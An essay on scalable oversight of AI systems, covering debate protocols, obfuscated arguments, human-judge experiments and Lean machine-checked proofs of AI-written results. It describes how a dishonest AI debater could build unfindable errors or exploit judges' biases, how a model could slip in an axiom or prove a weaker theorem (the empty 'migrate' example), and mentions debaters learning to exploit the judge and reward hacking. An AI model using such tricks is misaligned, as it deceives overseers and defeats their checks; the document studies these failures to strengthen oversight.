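Suppose the question is whether a million bits contain an odd number of ones. Changing any bit changes the answer, so the judge needs at least 20 queries. A circuit for this function needs 999,999 gates if each gate outputs whether its two inputs differ, so 23 queries are enough. Judges who choose their queries at random, and may be wrong a third of the time, still need at least log₂ n − 3 queries.

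The paper's main theorem combines the two limits:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

The left side is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial amounts of memory and advice, where the advice may depend on the input's length but not on the input itself. The right side is the class of problems for which the number of queries the judge needs grows no faster than a constant times log n. Every problem on the left is also on the right because it has a debate that a fast program can judge. Alice can write out each step of that program's work, Bob can dispute one step, and the judge reads only that step. Conversely, a judge who makes a × log₂ n queries can reach fewer than nᵃ places in the debate. The debaters can therefore leave out every round the judge can't reach, and a table of the judge's possible moves is short enough to serve as the advice.

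The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That is too optimistic, because 20 is the minimum and the constant in front of log n depends on the problem. If the program that judges the debate needs n³ gates, or 10¹⁸, cross-examination takes 63 queries, which is still very little to read.

If someone proved that some problem with easily checked solutions needs log₂ n + 6 queries, it would follow that the problem needs a circuit of at least 8n gates. When the paper appeared, the best proven lower bound for such problems was only about 5n gates.

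### When the theorem applies

Both debaters and the judge must know the exact computation being debated, and nobody has one that determines whether a change does what the company wants. Debaters can argue over whether a function returns $40 for a given refund, but someone must first decide that $40 is the right amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions about human values among their open problems.

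The honest debater must also be able to find the error. The theorem allows debaters unlimited computing power, so this is true by assumption.

Finally, the judge must never get the checked step wrong, because a single check decides the whole debate and nothing afterwards can correct a mistake. Rare errors would do little harm if they occurred at random, but if people misjudged even one kind of step in a thousand, a dishonest debater could steer every debate towards that kind. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) handles this more realistically, in a setting where a person questions one AI system. Its guarantees depend on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and both rates have to be supplied for each application.

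### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but can't tell which without learning something about the factors. Splitting the range into smaller parts leaves the same difficulty.

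Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the honest side could explain that checking the primality test is much easier than finding a factor. But they could build less obvious arguments of the same type for every physics question they studied. The judge then hears one debater say that each step is almost certainly right, and the other say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater can also say about a sound argument.

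Checking steps at random doesn't help much, because a sample can easily miss a single false step, just as it could miss the one command that deleted the backup. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough that the conclusion fails only when many steps are wrong.

Cross-examination avoids the problem by making Alice write everything down. Each gate is easy to check, so Bob can find the false one by going through them all. But for RSA-2048, a full list of possible factors would have far more lines than any computer could write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the general point that even when an AI system's calculation is short, the version that a person could judge may be too long for the system to produce.

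### Prover–estimator debate

A newer protocol, first published in 2025, doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
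4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right. An error means that Bob's new probabilities don't fit his previous ones in the early rounds, or the human judgement in the last round.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. Alice picks one, which is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she uses the same trick at the next level, his estimate is off by about 0.01, so Alice can't gain much from a flaw that neither of them can find.

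Bob could also give low probabilities to the parts of a good argument. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. Suppose a conclusion needs all 100 of its subclaims, and exactly one is wrong, equally likely to be any of them. Each subclaim then has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 100. If a conclusion needs only a majority of studies to support it, and two thirds do, ρ is about 4.

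An honest Alice is sure to come out ahead on average if her argument is stable and she knows the answer to every subclaim. If the argument isn't stable, she may lose even though she is right. Bob can still beat false claims, so the protocol fails by rejecting good work rather than accepting bad work.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, as long as each claim has very few subclaims. The bound on his effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per claim. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The protection against false claims also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. Three researchers found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the main theorem, then became co-authors of the current version.

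### Sampling the subclaims

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones she is wrong about, because picking one of the 66 at random gives him about a one in four chance of catching her.

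If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, one bad paper would reverse the result, so Bob objects that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses. The limit on sensitivity is the same ρ as in prover–estimator debate. Bob can use the form of any argument to calculate how often to pick each subclaim.

Each subclaim can have subclaims of its own. If Alice's original claim is false, following one path down through d levels, with one human judgement at the end, has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching her. The table shows how many such judgements give a 95% chance of catching her when every claim has 99 subclaims and ρ is 4.

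| Levels | Pieces at the bottom | Human judgements needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99 | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 47 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 191 |

These savings are large, but 191 full judgements are still far more than the 23 bits of cross-examination. If Bob could find a false piece among the 970,299, he could name it in 20 bits and the person would judge only that one. The other 190 judgements are needed because he can't find one.

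Li and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best possible. Any protocol that can question the human judge but has no information about how the judge reasons needs a number of questions, including Bob's, that grows in proportion to ρᵈ. Doubly-efficient debate, an older protocol, needs only one human judgement at the end, but the debaters have to work through every piece at the bottom. Unlike prover–estimator debate, the new protocol works on each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

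Software often lacks the stability that both protocols need. If the billing change works only when all 100 of its functions are right, ρ is 100 and sampling saves nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice supply enough overlapping tests that the case for her code doesn't depend on any one of them.

### Experiments with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one of two answers and is assigned the right one half the time.

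*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with human debaters, most of them from a university debating team. They had read a science fiction story that the judge never read. They argued over two answers to a question about the story and could show the judge short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to end the debate.

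Later studies used AI debaters and human judges who already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. The study ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies of about 11 minutes each, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the debater or adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 human judgements on little-known developments in science and technology. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

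The last column applies the noisy-label formula to the verdicts, treating the two possible answers as equally likely.

| Study | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with debate | Bits per debate verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | 74% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60.0% | 70.1% | 0.12 |
| Carro and colleagues | 48.8% | 57.6% | 0.02 |

Debate did better by about ten points each time, although the absolute figures aren't comparable because the questions differed. In the study by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, still not far above a coin toss. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate added almost nothing.

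These verdicts are much less accurate than those of the theorem's perfect judge, and rhetoric can make them worse. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the device swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. Judges were also right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of that gap may exist because the honest side spoke second in harder stories.

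None of these studies tests the few-bits claim directly, because the judges weighed a whole exchange instead of checking one disputed step. Michael and colleagues came closest. Their debaters quoted 3.5% of the story on average, or about 160 words, but the judge also read the arguments, and a session ran to about 1,000 words. At Brysbaert's reading speed, a session takes four minutes to read and the story about 19. Debate therefore cut the reading to roughly a fifth, a much smaller reduction than cross-examination's, which is from a million gates to 23 bits.

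Many of the mistakes in that study also involved failures of the theorem's assumptions. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. Some verdicts involved both. More skilled debaters could reduce the first kind of mistake, but they might also lie better. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over a single adviser. Accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with a single adviser.

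Training on debates would probably need AI judges for most of them, and results with AI judges are mixed. When Carro and colleagues used weaker models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. They also review other work from 2026, including one experiment in which training by debate reduced reward hacking and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar scalable oversight protocol in production.

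## Machine-checked proofs: reading the statement and not the proof

A debate judge depends on an opponent to point out bad steps. A proof checker is a program that checks every step itself, so a person can accept a proof of any length after reading only the statement being proved.

### What the checker does and what the person reads

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its main library, Mathlib, contains definitions and theorems that human experts have checked. Using Lean to check an AI system's argument works like this:

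1. The model or a person writes the statement, using definitions from Mathlib or new ones.
2. The model writes the proof, which may run to millions of lines.
3. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel tests whether each one follows by the rules of logic, and a single failure sinks the proof.
4. Lean lists the axioms, which are the assumptions that the proof uses without proving them.
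5. The person reads the statement, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms.

Readers need to check which axioms a machine-checked proof uses, because a model could add the desired result as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. They don't need to trust the model or know how it found the proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a proof of that theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

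The person also has to trust the kernel. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept a proof of something false, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). To reduce this risk, Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging proofs, can run a proof through another kernel as well as Lean's own, so a false proof would pass only if both kernels accepted it.

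### A valid proof of a weak statement

Suppose the billing agent writes a function that copies a list of invoices into the new database, and proves a theorem about it:

```
structure Invoice where
  id : Nat
  amount : Nat

def migrate (old : List Invoice) : List Invoice := []

theorem migrate_safe (old : List Invoice) :
    ∀ x : Invoice, x ∈ migrate old → x ∈ old := by
  intro x h
  simp [migrate] at h
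```

According to the theorem, every invoice in the new database was also in the old one. The proof is valid, but `migrate` returns an empty list. The theorem is true because the new database has no invoices.

Here the fault is visible in the code, but a real `migrate` might be thousands of lines long, and the programmer would be relying on the theorem to avoid reading it. They would have to notice from the statement that the arrow runs only one way. Replacing → with ↔ rules out lost invoices, but a function that copies every invoice twice would still pass, because ∈ tests only whether an invoice is in the list, not how many times it appears. The statement `List.Perm (migrate old) old` rules out both faults because it requires the two lists to contain the same items the same number of times.

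The programmer also has to read the definition of `Invoice`. It has no field for the customer, so none of these theorems guarantees that a bill goes to the right person.

Trying to prove a formal statement can reveal that it claims too much, but not that it claims too little. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows zero, which makes it false (0³ + 0³ = 0³). Lean accepts the statement, but no proof of it will compile.

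### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns algebraic circuits, which build a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication and can reuse intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials that circuits of moderate size can compute. VNP is a class that also contains the permanent of a matrix:

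PERM(A) = Σ_σ a_{1,σ(1)} × a_{2,σ(2)} × … × a_{n,σ(n)}

The sum runs over every way σ of picking one entry from each row and column. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on some terms, and small circuits can compute it.

Lance Fortnow explains the result on the blog page Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Anthropic's model proved that for some constant c, circuits for the permanent of a large n-by-n matrix need a size of at least

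2^(c (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c (log n)^(1/3))

If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the exponent of n is 3 when n is 2²⁷ and 10 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the size outgrows every fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that OpenAI's paper is 30 pages long and comes with about 440,000 lines. At six words a line and Brysbaert's reading speed, Anthropic's Lean proof would take about 31 hours to read and OpenAI's about 185.

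The part a person has to read is far shorter. *Why Lean* (chihchengliang, 2026) cites an estimate that 95% to 99% of such work needs no human review if the reader trusts Lean and Mathlib. For Anthropic's proof, that would leave 730 to 3,650 lines, or 18 to 92 minutes of reading at the same speed. These figures apply a general estimate to one project, and definitions take longer to read than prose. The reader would check, for example, that the Lean definition of a circuit lets circuits reuse intermediate results. If it didn't, the theorem would cover only a weaker kind of circuit, and even a valid proof would leave Valiant's question open.

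At the time of release, Anthropic stated in its repository that no human mathematician had checked the proof and that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statement matched the paper, Faisal reports. Those readers could in principle share a misreading with the model that wrote the statement, as an automated reviewer can share an agent's mistakes. That seems unlikely to matter here, because circuits and permanents have standard definitions and a second company's model reached the same conclusion in a separate proof. Aaronson considers the Lean versions a much stronger guarantee than a journal would normally demand, and is impatient with people who treat any small difference between the Lean and the prose as a refutation.

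The Lean code for OpenAI's version omits one result in the paper, a bound for circuits that only approximate the permanent, however closely. The code covers only circuits that compute the permanent exactly, so the approximate case rests on the written proof. Someone who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume that both cases had been machine-checked.

Reading the statement also shows that the result concerns only arithmetic circuits. P versus NP is still open, and Fortnow points out that the result doesn't imply the corresponding separation for circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates.

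### Statements written in advance

Three days before the VP ≠ VNP proofs, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he made with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. There was no paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day.

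They could do this so quickly because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis. Two programs confirmed that the new theorem matched that statement, so nobody had to decide whether an AI system had stated the hypothesis correctly. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, while Alpöge had announced a proof of a generalised version.

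Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, would like to extend this to other open problems by giving each one its own short file. Anyone with a solution could paste it into an online editor, which would show whether the code compiles, whether it changes the statement and which axioms it assumes. An overseer who fixes the statement first is also better off than the voters who could only accept or refuse the school board's budget, because the model can't choose a weaker theorem to prove.

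Someone still has to run the checker. When Buzzard tried to compile the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the work until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### When the formal statement falls short

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which Buzzard counts 290 with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, so these are cases of incomplete coverage, not mistranslation. OpenAI's Lean proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve, also covers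 a weaker theorem than the company announced, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

For some theorems, the statement itself is too long to check comfortably. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. A system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, and understanding that statement requires reading about 5,600 lines. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded. That is good evidence against a definition that leaves out a real group, since the theorem would then be false. It is weaker evidence against a definition that includes too much, for the same reason that `migrate_safe` was easy to prove.

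Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make a more general objection in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They argue that translating mathematics faithfully into a formal language is harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. This argument rules out a translator that is always right, but it doesn't establish how often a good one fails. They also show that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. This mismatch matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn from the written proof. An overseer who needs only the result can ignore it as long as the formal statement is the right one, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written one.

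Models have also had trouble writing formal statements about programs. In the 2025 Verina benchmark, Ye and colleagues gave language models 189 small programming tasks, and the best model wrote a correct and complete specification for about half of them. Current models are much stronger, so the rate is probably higher now.

### Specifications for software

In an interview with The Peterman Post, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that if people can express in mathematics what they care about in a program, they can verify it using Lean. A common form for such a claim is the Hoare triple:

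{P} C {Q}

The theorem is that if P is true before the command C runs, Q is true afterwards. For the billing project, P might be that every invoice in the old database has a unique number, and Q that the new database holds exactly the same invoices. If two old invoices share a number, P is false and the theorem guarantees nothing, even though the proof is valid, so someone has to check P against the actual data.

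Specifications for software can also be long. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, but the specification for seL4, a small operating-system kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009, took about 4,900. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had roughly 200,000 lines. A reader could skip the proof, but reading the specification instead of the code saved less than half the lines. The proof also assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

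A billing system probably falls somewhere between these. "No invoice disappears" takes one line to specify. A full specification of discounts, refunds and tax could be as long as the program, and if the agent writes it, the programmer again has to read a long AI-written document. A shorter specification leaves things out. For example, the theorem about `migrate` would hold even if the agent's next command deleted the only backup.

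### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending such proofs to AI systems that act in the world, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. People would examine the world model and the specification, and leave checking the AI system itself to the verifier.

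The guarantee can be a probability. Suppose the proof shows that in the world model, the chance of harm is at most ε. If the world model's probability for any event is within δ of the true one, then

true chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

The verifier can prove ε, but δ has to be estimated from observation. If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the overall bound is still about 1%.

The main criticism of the proposal, which Andrew Dickson made in 2024, is that a proof applies to a model and not to the world. He argued that for the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, nobody has a model or measurements detailed enough to make the proof useful. The school bus in Austin is a simpler example. "Never pass a school bus whose signals are active" is easy to write down, but a proof about it needs a model of how buses and flashing lights appear to the car's cameras in any weather, and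 the car's uncertainty was about what its cameras showed.

Testing could help establish δ, but thousands of harmless trials would be evidence of safety even without a proof. The proof adds most in situations that the tests didn't cover but the model still describes well. Supporters therefore favour starting in fields where engineers already have reliable models, using models that allow for their own uncertainty, and switching to a simple fallback when observations stop matching the predictions.

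Parts of the billing project would suit this approach. The world model could consist of two databases, a backup, and the commands that change them, and the specification could require that at least one complete copy of the invoices exists after every command. This specification is short enough for the programmer to read, and it would rule out deleting the last backup even when the deletion is hidden inside `migrate.py`. It would not cover a colleague who deletes the copy from another machine, unless the model included the colleague.
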